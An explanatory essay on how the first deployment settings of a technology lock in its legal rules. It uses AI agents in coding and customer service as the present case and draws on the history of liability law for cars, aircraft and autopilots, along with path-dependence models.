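# How the first deployment settings of a technology lock in its rules

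## What it means for early uses to fix a technology's rules

Judges, legislators, regulators and lawyers drafting contracts have to base their rules for a new technology on the uses they can see at the time. Those uses are seldom representative of what the technology will later do. A rule made for them may still be in force decades later, when it covers activities its makers never considered. Economists and legal scholars study this as path dependence, meaning that an outcome depends on the order of earlier events as well as on present conditions. The process starts in the technology's first deployment setting, which is the sector and kind of use in which people first adopt it at scale.

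AI agents now raise this question in practice. An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over several steps by using tools and acting on other systems. It might look up a customer's order and issue a refund, or edit a program, run it and fix what breaks. Companies adopted agents early for customer service and writing software, and contracts, rulings and habits of supervision are forming around those two jobs. A tribunal might decide who pays when a customer-service agent promises a refund the company never offered. Software firms might settle on a contract that makes the customer responsible for checking what the agent writes. Will the same answers hold for an agent that moves money between bank accounts, or one that updates a patient's list of medicines?

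### Where people use AI agents

Software development leads on almost every measure of activity. One of the largest samples comes from *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), which examined 998,481 tool calls on the public API that other companies use to build on Anthropic's Claude models. A tool call is a single action, such as running code or sending a message. Software engineering accounted for nearly half of the calls, while customer service, sales, finance and e-commerce each accounted for a few percent at most.

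In *How are AI agents used?*, Stein (2026) of the UK government's AI Security Institute counted tools instead of tool calls. The count covers 177,436 tools that developers published for agents between November 2024 and February 2026. Stein also gathered results from other platforms. The table shows those figures beside Anthropic's sample of tool calls.

| What the researchers counted | Period | Share in software or computing |
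|---|---|---|
| Downloads of public agent tools | Nov 2024 – Feb 2026 | 90% |
| Public agent tools | Nov 2024 – Feb 2026 | 67% |
| Text processed through OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models | May – Nov 2025 | 58% |
| All use of Anthropic's API | Nov 2025 | 52% |
| Tool calls on Anthropic's public API | late 2025 – early 2026 | nearly 50% |
| Queries to Comet, a browser agent from the company Perplexity | Jul – Oct 2025 | 30% |
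| Workers worldwide, for comparison | 2023 – 2024 | 2% |

Some of these numbers overstate coding's share of use. Anthropic's sample gives extra weight to long coding jobs, because a programming agent may edit the same file dozens of times and each edit counts as a tool call. Downloads measure installations rather than use, and Stein suspects that many are developers' trials. On Smithery, a registry that counts uses, the share of IT tools was nearer 80%. Still, even the lowest figure in the table is many times computing's share of the workforce. The same is true of Claude use as a whole, including chat. In its June Economic Index, Anthropic (2026) put computer and mathematical occupations at roughly 30% of use, against 4% of US employment.

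Agent use looks much more even across business functions when measured by counting firms. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 1,719 people, conducted for the consultancy McKinsey in May and June 2026, that asked where their organisations had gone beyond trials and were scaling agents. IDM's *Agent Use Follows Industry Value, Not Hype*, a trade magazine's digest of the survey, gives the shares as 12% in IT, 11% in knowledge management, 10% in software engineering and 9% in service operations, the category closest to customer service. The share was 5% in risk, legal and compliance work, and also 5% in strategy and corporate finance. Among companies with over $1 billion in revenue, the share scaling agents somewhere in the business rose from 27% to 40% in a year, while the share among smaller companies stayed at 22%.

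Coding came first by volume. Customer service was among the early uses by number of firms, but it was not far ahead of the rest. Stein cites a survey of people who build agents in which 48% of the 69 who answered had deployed them for technology tasks and 44% for finance and banking. The sample is small, but it suggests that sectors did not adopt agents one after another.

How much a technology is used is a poor guide to where its law will come from, because courts make law by deciding disputes. A coding agent mostly works for a business under contract with its supplier, while a customer-service agent makes promises to the public. Such promises led a Canadian tribunal to hold an airline responsible for its chatbot's statements in 2024. A rare use can also produce a large case. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) describes a suit that California brought against the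 OpenAI Foundation on 16 November 2026, after alleged cyberattacks involving OpenAI's agents and models. The state alleges that OpenAI developed and tested highly capable models without adequate safeguards.

In the early uses, people are also usually watching, and most mistakes can be undone. Anthropic judged that 73% of the tool calls in its sample had some human involvement, which it treats as an upper bound, and that only 0.8% of the actions were irreversible. A programmer can run the code and see whether it works, but Anthropic notes that checking an agent's output in law, medicine or finance may take significant effort. Anyone who builds a rule around human review is therefore relying on experience from a setting where review is easy.

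These conditions are already shifting. In Stein's data, tools that let an agent change something in the outside world, rather than read or analyse it, grew from 27% to 65% of use in sixteen months, and tools for financial transactions were among those growing fast. Coding still leads, and its share of Anthropic's API traffic was still growing in early 2026, according to the company's March Economic Index (Anthropic, 2026).

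### Order, persistence and spread

"Early uses fix the rules" combines the claims that the first rule would have been different if another use had come first, that it stays in force after conditions change, and that people apply it to settings other than the one they made it for. Any of these can be true while the others are false. For example, a legislature might write a statute around hobbyists and repeal it five years later, or a rule for call centres might last a century without anyone applying it to a hospital.

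Evidence that order matters can come first from the rule-makers' own reasons, when a judgment, hearing or committee report relies on features peculiar to the early use. Those reasons are weak evidence on their own, because the same people might have reached the same rule from another starting point. Showing that order matters therefore also requires a comparison with a place or period that began differently. If agents had started in hospitals in one country and in call centres in another, and both countries ended up with the same liability rule, then order made little difference. Such comparisons are rarely conclusive, because countries also differ in their courts, wealth and lobbies, and a country that adopts a technology late can copy the rules of one that adopted it early.

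It is easy to check whether an old rule is still in force, but harder to show lock-in, a state in which a rule stays because it has become difficult to change, even if another rule would now serve better. Failed attempts at repeal are useful evidence, especially where the record shows who opposed them and what they stood to lose. Late adopters that write their own rules under present conditions also provide evidence. If they choose the old rule too, its survival elsewhere may need no historical explanation. For AI agents, some obstacles to changing the rules are already building up inside firms. Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026) draws on interviews at 58 companies, where people said that the most valuable uses often involved reorganising roles and workplaces around AI. A company that has reorganised its staff to suit one set of rules has a reason to resist changing them.

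A rule's spread leaves written evidence, such as a later court citing the earlier decision, a later statute copying its wording, or a drafter reusing a clause from a software contract in a banking one. To show that the early use fixed the later rule, there must also be some reason to think that the later setting would otherwise have had a different rule, since sensible people facing similar problems often arrive at the same rule independently. Banking and medicine are also demanding tests because they already have regulators, licensing and a large body of law, so a rule from customer service would meet existing rules there.

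The European Union's AI Act is an untidy example of early uses fixing a technology's rules. The Commission proposed it in April 2021 and it entered into force in August 2024, before agents were in wide use. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) point out in *Regulating AI Agents* that its definition of an AI system, which includes "varying levels of autonomy", is broad enough to cover most agents, so the rules reached them without a separate decision by lawmakers. They argue that the Act fits agents poorly because it rests on the tacit assumption that a system's limits are clear at deployment, its risks stay fairly stable, and its makers and users have distinct roles. The text also reflects the order in which the technologies arrived, since lawmakers added separate rules for general-purpose models late in the negotiations.

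The case is evidence against the persistence of early rules, at least of their timetables. In June 2026 the Council of the EU approved a delay of the Act's obligations for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028. The EU would plausibly have written a different law if it had encountered agents first, but nobody can observe that alternative to confirm it.

### Why early events can weigh so much

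The economist W. Brian Arthur explained path dependence with an urn process that the mathematician George Pólya had studied long before. The urn starts with one red ball and one white ball. Someone draws a ball at random, puts it back, adds another ball of the same colour, and repeats the process.

On the first draw, red and white each have a probability of 1/2. Say it is red. The urn now holds two red balls and one white, so the chance of red on the second draw is 2/3. If red comes up again, the urn holds three red and one white, and the chance of red on the third draw is 3/4. The probability of starting with three reds in a row is therefore

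1/2 × 2/3 × 3/4 = 1/4,

twice the 1/8 that a fair coin would give. A red followed by a white has probability 1/2 × 1/3 = 1/6, and so does a white followed by a red. After two draws, then, the urn is equally likely (1/3 each) to hold three reds and a white, two of each, or one red and three whites.

As more balls are drawn, the proportion of red settles at a value between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely beforehand. Early draws affect the proportion most. The first draw moves it from 1/2 to either 2/3 or 1/3, while a draw from an urn of a hundred balls moves it by less than one percentage point. If the first draw is red, the chance that red ends up in the majority is 3/4. If the first three draws are all red, the chance is 15/16.

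As a rough legal analogy, let each ball be a ruling that takes one of two approaches, and suppose each new judge picks an earlier ruling at random and follows it. One approach can come to dominate without being better than the other. The model is crude and differs from real law in at least two ways. First, its judges never consider the merits. Second, only the number of draws of each color matters in the urn, not their order. Red, red, white has the same probability as white, red, red (1/12), and both leave the same balls in the urn. In actual courts, hearing the same cases in a different order may change the rule.

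The simple urn also has no lock-in, since the minority colour never drops out. Arthur illustrated lock-in with a different example, which Liebowitz and Margolis (1998) reproduce in *Path Dependence*. Two technologies compete, and each becomes more valuable as more people adopt it. Technology A is worth 10 to its first adopter and gains 1 for every ten earlier adoptions. Technology B starts at 4 and gains 3. The first adopter chooses A, which makes A more attractive to the next, so nobody ever has a reason to start using B. After a hundred adoptions A is worth 20. B would have been worth 34 if those adopters had chosen it, but it is still worth only 4 to a newcomer. Contract terms may behave in a similar way, since lawyers know what a widely used clause means and courts have already settled its meaning.

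### When a lasting rule is a mistake

The economists Liebowitz and Margolis think people draw far too much from examples of this kind. They separate three degrees of path dependence. In the first, an early choice has lasting effects but does no harm. For example, a factory that picks a power system and keeps it for decades may have chosen well. In the second, the choice turns out to be regrettable and costly to undo, but they don't call the result inefficient because nobody could have known that at the time. They count only the third degree as a failure, and it requires the outcome to be remediable, meaning that a better arrangement was feasible, people could have recognised it, and its benefits exceeded all the costs of getting there, including the administrative ones.

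Liebowitz and Margolis object that persistence alone is evidence of first-degree path dependence at most, yet people who tell stories of lock-in tend to write as if it proved the third degree. In the standard story, the QWERTY keyboard supposedly beat August Dvorak's better design by getting there first. Liebowitz and Margolis traced most of the claims for the Dvorak layout to Dvorak's own writings, and found that Dvorak himself, as a lieutenant commander, had supervised a US Navy study in its favour. In video recording, Sony's Beta format lost to VHS despite a two-year head start. They add that Arthur's table leaves out what people do to avoid a bad outcome. The owner of technology B could cut prices for early adopters, and adopters who expected a hundred others to follow would choose B from the start.

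Less of this carries over to law than one might think, as Liebowitz and Margolis acknowledge, because nobody owns a better liability rule and can get rich by selling it. Politicians and inventive litigators only partly fill the entrepreneur's role, and judges follow precedent on purpose. The two economists are therefore "less sanguine" about law that evolves from earlier law. But the one legal test they cite, Bruce Kobayashi and Larry Ribstein's study of how American states adopted statutes for limited liability companies, went against path dependence. It found a strong tendency towards uniformity, but no particular tendency for the first version of a provision to become the standard one. Legislatures can amend statutes when they like, so the result may have little bearing on rules that courts make case by case.

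An invented case makes the degrees easier to see. Suppose regulators, with coding in mind, require a person to approve every step an agent takes, and the requirement still binds banks in 2036. If approval is worthwhile in banking, the rule's survival is harmless. If it proves wasteful in a way no one could have foreseen, that is bad luck. To call it a mistake in the strong sense, a critic would have to name a workable alternative that people knew about and show that switching would have been worthwhile. Ignorance may not be an excuse for long, because Anthropic, which sells agents and has an obvious stake, is already arguing against such a requirement.

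### Collingridge's dilemma

David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, argued in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) that a society can easily change the course of a young technology but does not yet know enough about its effects to choose a course. By the time the effects are plain, firms, users and other laws have usually adapted to the technology, and changing it has become slow and expensive. In the terms of Liebowitz and Margolis, early rule-makers should expect a good deal of second-degree path dependence however careful they are. Waiting does not avoid the problem, because habits and contracts become harder to change in the meantime. Deloitte (2026) found that 74% of the companies it surveyed planned to deploy AI agents within two years, while 21% had a mature model for governing them.

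The dilemma describes a tendency, and technologies do not always become entrenched when it predicts. Entrenchment can also provoke opposition. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, lists path dependence and lock-in among the mechanisms likely to shape AI's spread, along with mobilisation and countermobilisation, and expects that events may branch or reverse. The argument is conceptual and not based on measurement, but it suggests looking for people who tried to overturn a rule when studying the history of any rule that lasted.

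### The legal terms

A liability regime is the set of rules that determines who pays for a harm and under what conditions. For AI agents, the candidates are usually the developer, which builds the model or system, and the deployer, the company or person that puts it to use. The hardest cases are those in which the technology harms someone who has no contract with either.

Negligence is liability for harm caused by a failure to take reasonable care. A court asks, roughly, whether a sensible person in the defendant's place would have foreseen this kind of harm and taken a precaution, given how likely and serious the harm was and how burdensome the precaution would have been. The defendant need not have foreseen exactly how the harm would happen. Blycha and colleagues argue from this that a deployer cannot excuse itself by saying its agent behaved unpredictably, because the unpredictability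 is part of the foreseeable risk.

Strict liability is liability for harm regardless of the care taken. Common-law courts have long applied it to people who keep wild animals or use explosives. Whether deployers of AI agents should bear it is an open question. Blycha and colleagues, who are promoting their own legal and technical system for registering agents, warn that strict liability would deter people from using agents unless deployers had a way to manage and insure the risk.

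Product liability makes manufacturers and sellers legally responsible for injuries from defective products. It is often strict, meaning the injured person need not prove carelessness. They must still prove a defect, however, and arguments about whether a design was defective can closely resemble arguments about negligence. Under the EU's 2024 product liability directive, courts assessing a defect consider a product's ability to keep learning after it reaches the market.

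An immunity is a legal protection that bars a class of claims. A defendant who has one wins even if they were careless, usually at an early stage of the case. Courts therefore seldom decide what reasonable care would have been where an immunity applies, so the ordinary rules stop developing for as long as it lasts.

A precedent is an earlier court decision that later courts follow in similar cases. In common-law countries, a higher court's decisions bind the courts below it. Judges don't have to follow a decision from another country or state, or from a minor tribunal, but they may find it persuasive and adopt its reasoning. In each case, a court has to decide whether the facts are similar enough for the same rule to apply, such as whether a bank's agent is enough like a shop's chatbot.

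## How courts turn the first cases into general rules

When a judge decides a lawsuit over a new machine, lawyers can use the judge's reasoning to argue later cases. Several people have to act before that reasoning becomes a general rule. Someone has to sue instead of settling or giving up. The judge has to choose older cases that resemble the dispute and give a reason that applies beyond the two parties. Later judges then have to cite it. A technology's early uses can shape the rule at each step, as the long record of automobile cases shows.

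### The disputes that reach court

In October 1898 a man drove a steam carriage he had built along a street in Rochester, New York. A delivery horse hitched to a thirty-pound weight bolted in fright, causing $17.45 in damage to its wagon and harness. A city court awarded the owners that sum plus $25 for the horse's lost value, reasoning that a horse that has bolted once is more likely to bolt again. In *Nason v. West* (1900), a New York county court reversed the award. The decision appears to be the first published American ruling in a suit over an accident involving a car.

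Problems with frightened horses gave little indication of how deadly cars would become. In *Dangerous Instrumentality*, an anthropologist's study of car law, Jain (2004) notes that the first recorded American death by automobile came in 1899, and that within 25 years cars were the country's leading cause of accidental death.

The legal scholar Kyle Graham found the same mismatch in 2012 when comparing how courts had applied tort law, the law of compensation for civil wrongs, to cars, aeroplanes, radio and television, and Tasers. Graham identified five themes. Most importantly here, the first cases may be unlike later lawsuits but still produce rules that last surprisingly long. Judges also tend to sort early cases by analogies based on similarities of form, which hold up poorly over time. They find it hard to separate a technology's unreasonable risks from the benefits people expect of it.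 Early adopters have more trouble than later, mainstream customers in identifying a claim and winning it. Few people sue while it is unclear whether a claim exists, and that uncertainty can last for years.

The shortage of lawsuits matters because courts learn only from the disputes people bring them. When a horse ran away, the damage was modest and it was obvious who was to blame. It was much harder for someone hurt by a badly designed car to prove that the design was at fault, and for decades hardly anyone sued on those grounds.

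### Choosing the analogy

The Rochester judge cited no earlier car cases and instead compared the car with other things that had frightened horses. Courts in Indiana and Minnesota had refused to make cyclists pay damages, and electric streetcars had caused many runaways. The judge observed that even a prairie wagon drawn by four oxen might alarm a city horse, and that its owner would owe nothing if he drove carefully. The same was true, the judge reasoned, of a careful motorist whose car made no more noise and vapour than others of its kind. The "temporary inconvenience and dangers" of the new vehicles had to give way to their larger benefits. The opinion illustrates Graham's point about risks and benefits, because a judge in 1900 could imagine the benefits of the car more easily than the deaths it would cause.

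The same opinion also shows that a judge who considers an old rule's purpose can exempt a new machine that fits its wording. A New York statute required anyone driving a steam vehicle on a public street to send a person at least an eighth of a mile ahead to warn travellers. The steam carriage fit that wording, but the judge declined to apply the statute because legislators had passed it before automobiles were in use and had aimed it at traction engines, which were heavy and noisy.

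Jain thinks American courts compared the car with the wrong things. They likened it to horses, carriages and bicycles, and passed over steamships and railways, which Congress had regulated for safety. Starting from the railway would have made courts consider a whole system of roads, signals and bystanders, rather than just a vehicle and its driver. Jain argues that if courts had used the steamship analogy, the cost of injuries might have been distributed very differently.

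That is plausible, but railway law would not obviously have helped the injured. Railway cases had already established that a company need not pay when the ordinary noise of a train frightens a horse. The Supreme Court of California's *Parsons v. Crown Disposal Co* (1997) traces the rule through an Alabama decision of 1891 and scores of others like it. Gifford (2018), in *Technological Triggers to Tort Revolutions*, argues that locomotives and other powerful machines moved American accident law from strict liability to negligence. Judges who reasoned from railways might therefore have reached much the same results as those who reasoned from horses.

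### Stating a reason

When a judge says that a motorist need not pay *because* the car made no unusual noise, that reason applies to every car that makes no unusual noise. Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes thought it a merit of the common law that judges decide the case first and work out the principle afterwards. Schauer, in *Do Cases Make Bad Law?*, thinks this may be a defect, because the facts of the present case are more vivid to a judge than those of future cases. The present case therefore seems more typical than it is, and the judge writes a rule to suit it.

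Psychologists call this the availability heuristic, the habit of judging how common something is by how easily it comes to mind. Schauer and Zeckhauser (2010), in *The Trouble with Cases*, compare the judge to someone who has just heard of a death from a rattlesnake bite and so overestimates such deaths relative to deaths from bee stings. Knowing about the bias only partly corrects it, because an appeals court has no investigators to find out what the other cases look like, and the litigants usually have no interest in describing them. Handing the job to legislators or regulators would not be enough either, since they also write rules around one or two memorable events.

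In *Judges as Rulemakers*, law professor Emily Sherwin accepts most of this diagnosis but thinks the problem is less severe. She argues that looking up precedents and comparing their facts forces judges to consider situations beyond the case before them, which is useful even if the precedents deserve no special respect. Courts can also wait until a rule has won support in a good number of cases before treating it as binding. Sherwin offers these points as analysis and says she has no data to support them.

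The reply seems weakest for new technologies, because the earlier cases all concern something else. The Rochester judge consulted precedents about bicycles and traction engines, but could not have learned from them what happens when a car hits a child at speed.

In Sherwin's account, Schauer doubts that later cases will reliably correct early mistakes. People tend to go to trial when the outcome is uncertain and to settle when it is clear, so once a ruling has made the answer look clear, even wrongly, judges get fewer chances to reconsider it. Schauer also worries about the opposite mistake, in which a judge moved by one hard case throws out a rule that produces the right result in nearly every other case.

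### Repeating it

A New York appeals court reversed the Rochester decision in 1901, but California's highest court still quoted it in 1997, in *Parsons*. In that case, a man was riding his horse on a bridle path in Burbank when a garbage truck behind a nearby restaurant lifted and shook a bin full of bottles and cans. The horse bucked and the man landed on concrete. The court reviewed cases about locomotives, steam cars, steamrollers and a large reel of telephone cable. It found that someone who runs a useful machine in its normal way is not careless merely because a horse takes fright, so the garbage company did not have to pay.

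This looks like a clear but modest example of an early ruling that lasted and a rule that spread from one machine to the next. The rule came from trains and was older than the car. It applied only to frightened horses, and it always had exceptions, for instance when a driver made unnecessary noise or saw that a horse was already panicking and did nothing. Two of the seven Californian justices dissented, and the appeals court below had decided for the rider, so the judges were not applying precedent automatically. The majority also thought the rule was sensible. In Liebowitz and Margolis's terms, this may be no more than first-degree path dependence, where history has a lasting effect but does no harm.

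Legal treatises, as well as judges, can spread early rulings. Xenophon Huddy's treatise on automobile law came out in 1906, when there was very little such law, and courts were citing it by 1907. Huddy presented it as a plain collection of the law, but Jain reads it as an argument for the motorist and thinks that courts made its claims true by relying on them.

### Why the order of cases can matter

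Hathaway, in *Path Dependence in the Law*, distinguishes three kinds of path dependence in judge-made law. The first is increasing returns, in which each decision makes a similar decision more likely, much as each draw does in the urn model. The second, evolutionary path dependence, is borrowed from biology. The law changes little for long periods and then changes abruptly, but judges have to build the new rule from the old ones. The third, sequencing, comes from rational choice theory and concerns the order in which people consider competing options.

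Sequencing is the least intuitive, so an invented example may help. Three judges have to choose a liability regime for a new machine, and they rank the options like this:

| | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge A | strict liability | negligence | immunity |
| Judge B | negligence | immunity | strict liability |
| Judge C | immunity | strict liability | negligence |

Two of the three judges prefer strict liability to negligence, two prefer negligence to immunity, and two prefer immunity to strict liability. If each lawsuit raises only one choice between two regimes, and the court does not reconsider a regime it has rejected, the outcome depends on which lawsuit comes first, even though the judges' opinions stay the same. If the first is between strict liability and negligence, the court chooses strict liability, then replaces it with immunity in the next lawsuit, which protects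 the defendant completely. If the first is between negligence and immunity, the court chooses negligence, then replaces it with strict liability, which makes the defendant pay for everything.

Hathaway proposes that, other things being equal, courts should relax the duty to follow precedent where path dependence is likely to be especially harmful. Early rulings on a new technology seem like good candidates because they rest on the least representative facts. But businesses and insurers plan around settled rules, and a precedent known to be provisional is harder to plan around. A judge would also have to guess how much harm a mistake will do, and Collingridge said that such harms are hard to predict while a technology is young.

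Callander and Clark (2017), in *Precedent and Doctrine in a Complicated World*, model the process mathematically. They arrange all possible cases along a line by their facts, with similar cases next to each other. Each case has a correct answer, a number that is positive if the court should permit the conduct and negative if it should not. The further the number is from zero, the clearer the case. Their running example is whether a police search was reasonable. Plotted along the line, the answers form a jagged random path around a steady trend, so neighbouring cases usually have similar answers but sometimes differ unexpectedly. A high court discovers the correct answer to a case by hearing it. Lower courts must decide the cases in between, and the best they can do is reason by analogy from the nearest precedent on each side.

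If those precedents lie at positions *a* and *b* and have answers *A* and *B*, the best estimate for a case at position *x* is

*A* + (*x* − *a*)/(*b* − *a*) × (*B* − *A*).

Suppose a precedent at 0 has the answer +4 and another at 10 has the answer −2. For a case at 6, the estimate is 4 + 0.6 × (−6) = 0.4, so lower courts permit the conduct. They switch to forbidding it at about 6.7, where the estimate crosses zero. Then the high court hears the case at 6 and finds that the correct answer is −3. The line from +4 to −3 crosses zero at about 3.4, so this one surprising ruling leads lower courts to forbid everything between 3.4 and 6.7, which they previously permitted.

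The high court in the model chooses its cases with this in mind. It is least sure of the right answer at 5, halfway between the two precedents, while the closest call is at 6.7. Callander and Clark prove that the most useful case to hear lies between those points. What the court finds there determines which case is worth hearing next, so the law is path dependent. The rules also grow more complicated over time, never simpler, because a surprising answer can create an exception and no single case can remove one.

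The model leaves out judges' mistakes. In it, hearing a case reveals the correct answer, so a court that heard the same cases in a different order would end up with the same rule. Order matters only because it affects which cases the court hears. For the same disputes to produce different rules, judges must be able to get a case wrong and then rely on that decision in later cases.

Suppose, then, that judges have nothing but analogy. An owner lends out a machine, the borrower carelessly hurts someone, and the court must decide whether the owner pays. Machines sit on a scale of danger from 0 to 10. Existing law has a ruling on a bicycle, at 0, whose owner did not pay, and one on a wagonload of dynamite, at 10, whose owner did. Each judge follows the ruling on the nearest machine, and that decision then counts as a precedent for the next judge. Three disputes come along:

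| Machine | Danger | Lightest machine heard first | Heaviest machine heard first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motor tricycle | 4 | Owner does not pay (nearest: bicycle) | Owner pays (nearest: family car) |
| Family car | 6 | Owner does not pay (nearest: tricycle) | Owner pays (nearest: truck) |
| Truck | 7 | Owner does not pay (nearest: family car) | Owner pays (nearest: dynamite) |

All three results flip. When the tricycle comes first, owners pay only for machines above 8.5, halfway between the truck and the dynamite. When the truck comes first, they pay for any machine above 2. A fourth owner, whose machine sits at 5, therefore pays only if the truck comes first.

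If the judges had compared every machine only with the bicycle and the dynamite, the order of the cases would not have mattered. The tricycle's owner would have owed nothing, and the other two owners would have paid. Order matters because judges treat an earlier analogy as if it were as reliable as the ruling it came from. Sherwin's advice to wait before treating a new rule as binding would reduce this problem.

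### A boy, a borrowed car and a court in Georgia

A Georgia court faced such a dispute in 1907, in *Lewis v. Amorous*. On 25 September 1905, nine-year-old Branch Lewis Jr. was on his way to join friends skating on an Atlanta road when a car ran into the children without warning and killed him. The driver, Percy Pybus, was 19 and had no licence. He had borrowed the car from Clinton Amorous, whose father Martin owned it. The boy's mother, Rosa Lewis, sought $20,000 in damages from Martin Amorous and the two men who ran the garage where he kept the car. Everyone agreed that Pybus had been negligent, and the dispute was over whether anyone else had to pay.

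Lewis's lawyers argued that Pybus was the owner's agent, but the court saw no sign that he was on the owner's business. It gave the example of a chauffeur who hits someone. The employer may have to pay if the chauffeur was working, but not if he had taken the car out for pleasure. This was the old law of masters and servants, and it suited the first motorists, who were mostly rich.

The lawyers also argued that a car was a "dangerous instrumentality" like dynamite or a savage animal, so its owner should be liable for harm it caused when someone else was driving. The court replied that the danger came from "the ferocity of those who drive them". It added that few judges could afford a car, but some had ridden in one and found that it was often hard to get it to move at all.

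The joke is an unusually clear example of judges drawing on a feature peculiar to an early product, but it may not have affected the ruling. The court also argued that cars are usually harmless until a person drives them, which would be true even of a perfectly reliable car.

Jain reports that courts cited *Lewis* widely in the following decades, and places it among the rulings that made accidents the fault of careless drivers. By the 1910s safety officials were concentrating on driver education and traffic engineering. Jain argues that the court had other options under existing law, such as asking whether an owner is careless to let an unlicensed youth take the car. In 1931 a dissenting judge in Washington, DC, argued that owners should answer for a borrower's negligence because the borrower often has no money.

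Legislators and other judges were already working around *Lewis* in ways that did not require anyone to declare it wrong. In 1915 Georgia's own Supreme Court accepted that a parent who keeps a car for the household must pay when a member of the household drives it negligently. In 1924 New York's legislature made owners responsible for anyone driving with their permission. *Hands Off the Wheel* (Pearl, 2019) studies the same move from horses to cars and concludes that scholars overemphasise the part law plays in such transitions, which is a caution against blaming too much on one opinion.

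### Florida's different answer

In *Southern Cotton Oil Co. v. Anderson* (1920), Florida's Supreme Court accepted the argument that had failed for Rosa Lewis. It classed the automobile as a dangerous instrumentality and made an owner who lets someone else drive liable for that person's negligence. The owner's liability is strict only in that the owner's own care is no defence; the injured person must still show that the driver was careless. Lewis would probably have won under this rule if the court had treated the son's loan of the car as the father's consent, because everyone agreed that the driver in her case had been negligent.

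Florida's courts extended the rule to a golf cart in 1984 and a construction loader in 2018. The legislature has capped what some owners have to pay, and in 2005 Congress barred most such claims against car rental companies, but the rule has lasted more than a century.

Georgia and its neighbour Florida adopted different rules for cars, and the difference was still visible generations later. That is better evidence that early choices matter than anything in the Georgia opinion alone. It is less clear that the order of events explains each state's choice. Florida's judges ruled thirteen years after Georgia's, when cars were far more common and had killed many more people, so they may simply have known more. But most courts that considered the question in the 1920s had the same knowledge and still refused to call cars dangerous instrumentalities.

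### Seventy years to reach the design of the car

If accidents are the driver's fault, there is little reason to ask whether the manufacturer could have built a safer car. For a long time an injured buyer usually could not sue the manufacturer, because the buyer's contract was with the dealer. New York's highest court removed that obstacle in 1916 in *MacPherson v. Buick*, after the spokes of a car's wheel crumbled. It held that a manufacturer must take care in making anything that would endanger life if made negligently. But this rule covered only bad parts and did not apply to a car built exactly as its makers intended.

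Jain describes lawsuits over children hurt by the shape of parked cars. In California, six-year-old Charles Hatch walked into a nine-inch radiator ornament and lost an eye. The court ruled for Ford in 1958, partly because neither the boy's lawyers nor the court could find a precedent for the duty the lawyers claimed. In Texas, seven-year-old David Kahn rode his bicycle into the tail fin of a 1957 Dodge. The Texas court relied heavily on the California ruling when it held in 1963 that a manufacturer need not make a parked car safe for a child to cycle into. A Delaware court cited both rulings in 1974, in a case where a glass headlight had cut the tendons in a child's knee. California's decision didn't bind either court, but both treated it as a precedent, even though it rested partly on the lack of one.

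People injured inside the car had more success. In *Evans v. General Motors* (1966), a driver had died when another vehicle struck the side of his Chevrolet, which had no side rails in its frame. A federal appeals court held that General Motors had no duty to design for collisions because they were not part of a car's intended purpose, even if the manufacturer could foresee them. Two years later, in *Larsen v. General Motors*, a different federal appeals court considered the case of a driver whose steering column was pushed back into his head in a head-on crash. It held that manufacturers must take reasonable care to design cars that limit crash injuries, since crashes are a foreseeable result of driving. Courts around the country followed *Larsen*, and the court that had decided *Evans* abandoned it in 1977.

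Almost seventy years passed between the first recorded death and *Larsen*, partly because of the focus on drivers and partly because the science of crash injuries didn't make much of its progress until the 1950s. But the idea that design could save lives already existed in the first decade of the century, when an inventor was patenting a scoop to catch pedestrians.

Courts also borrowed rules made for other products. In 1960 New Jersey's Supreme Court upheld a claim over a new car that had veered into a wall, although the trial judge had found no evidence of negligence. The court drew on a doctrine that, according to Time's *Torts a Big Stick for Consumers*, had previously applied to ordinary sales only for food and drink. The judges saw no good reason to treat a defective car differently from a bottled drink with a fly in it. Applying an existing rule to a new product can therefore undo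 an early bias as well as extend one. Bystanders gained least, and in 2004 Jain found that courts had still not extended the duty to design cars for crashes to cover pedestrians hit by them.

### Aircraft started from the other end

At first, the law of flying favoured people on the ground. In 1822 a New York court heard a case against a balloonist who had come down in a vegetable garden and called for help. A crowd then broke through the fences and trampled the crop. The balloon itself did about $15 of damage, but the court made the balloonist pay for the crowd's damage too, $90 in all.

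A century later, a model statute made aircraft owners strictly liable for harm to people and property below, even if no one had been careless, and more than twenty states adopted it. The rule was attractive because people on the ground gained little from early aviation and could do nothing to protect themselves. It also had the support of legislatures and leading scholars, but it still faded. The drafters withdrew the model statute in 1943. Most states that had adopted the rule dropped it, and courts elsewhere increasingly required proof of negligence, as Washington's Supreme Court did in 1987. Only a handful of states still apply strict liability.

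Most American courts treated the car as an ordinary object from the beginning and the aeroplane as an extraordinary one, yet both ended up mainly under negligence. This counts against the idea that first rules usually stick. A simpler explanation is that judges reserve strict liability for things that strike them as unusual, and few technologies stay unusual for long. If so, the first rule affects how long the law takes to settle much more than which rule it settles on. Florida's rule for car owners is an exception, though even that rule requires someone to have driven negligently.

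The history of autopilots fits the lock-in story more closely. Madeleine Elish and Tim Hwang, who traced their legal history in the United States, found that legislators and courts fitted them into existing law with little fuss, though the two had expected that such automation might upset the rules on who pays for a crash. Legislators and courts kept their attention on the human crew even as the machine took over more of the flying. In a 1949 case from Ohio, where an Army aircraft on autopilot had collided with a private plane, the court held that the people in charge still had to keep a constant lookout.

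That duty came from the days of manual flying, but it was still defensible in 1949, when a pilot could look out of the window and take the controls. It becomes harder to defend as the crew becomes less able, in practice, to notice and correct a mistake. The duty also shields the manufacturer from some of the blame, so it gives the manufacturer no reason to complain as the crew's ability declines.

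### How far courts correct themselves

Michael Gerhardt, a scholar of constitutional law, argued in 2005 that precedent creates path dependence only to a limited degree. He looked at the US Supreme Court, whose justices can overrule an earlier decision, confine it to its facts, or choose among conflicting precedents. The justices take their vocabulary and questions from earlier cases, but those cases seldom determine the answer. The Supreme Court is unusual, however, because no other court can reverse it and it picks most of its own cases. A trial judge in Atlanta in 1910 had much less freedom to ignore *Lewis*. In accident law, unlike constitutional law, a legislature can change a bad rule with an ordinary statute, as New York's did.

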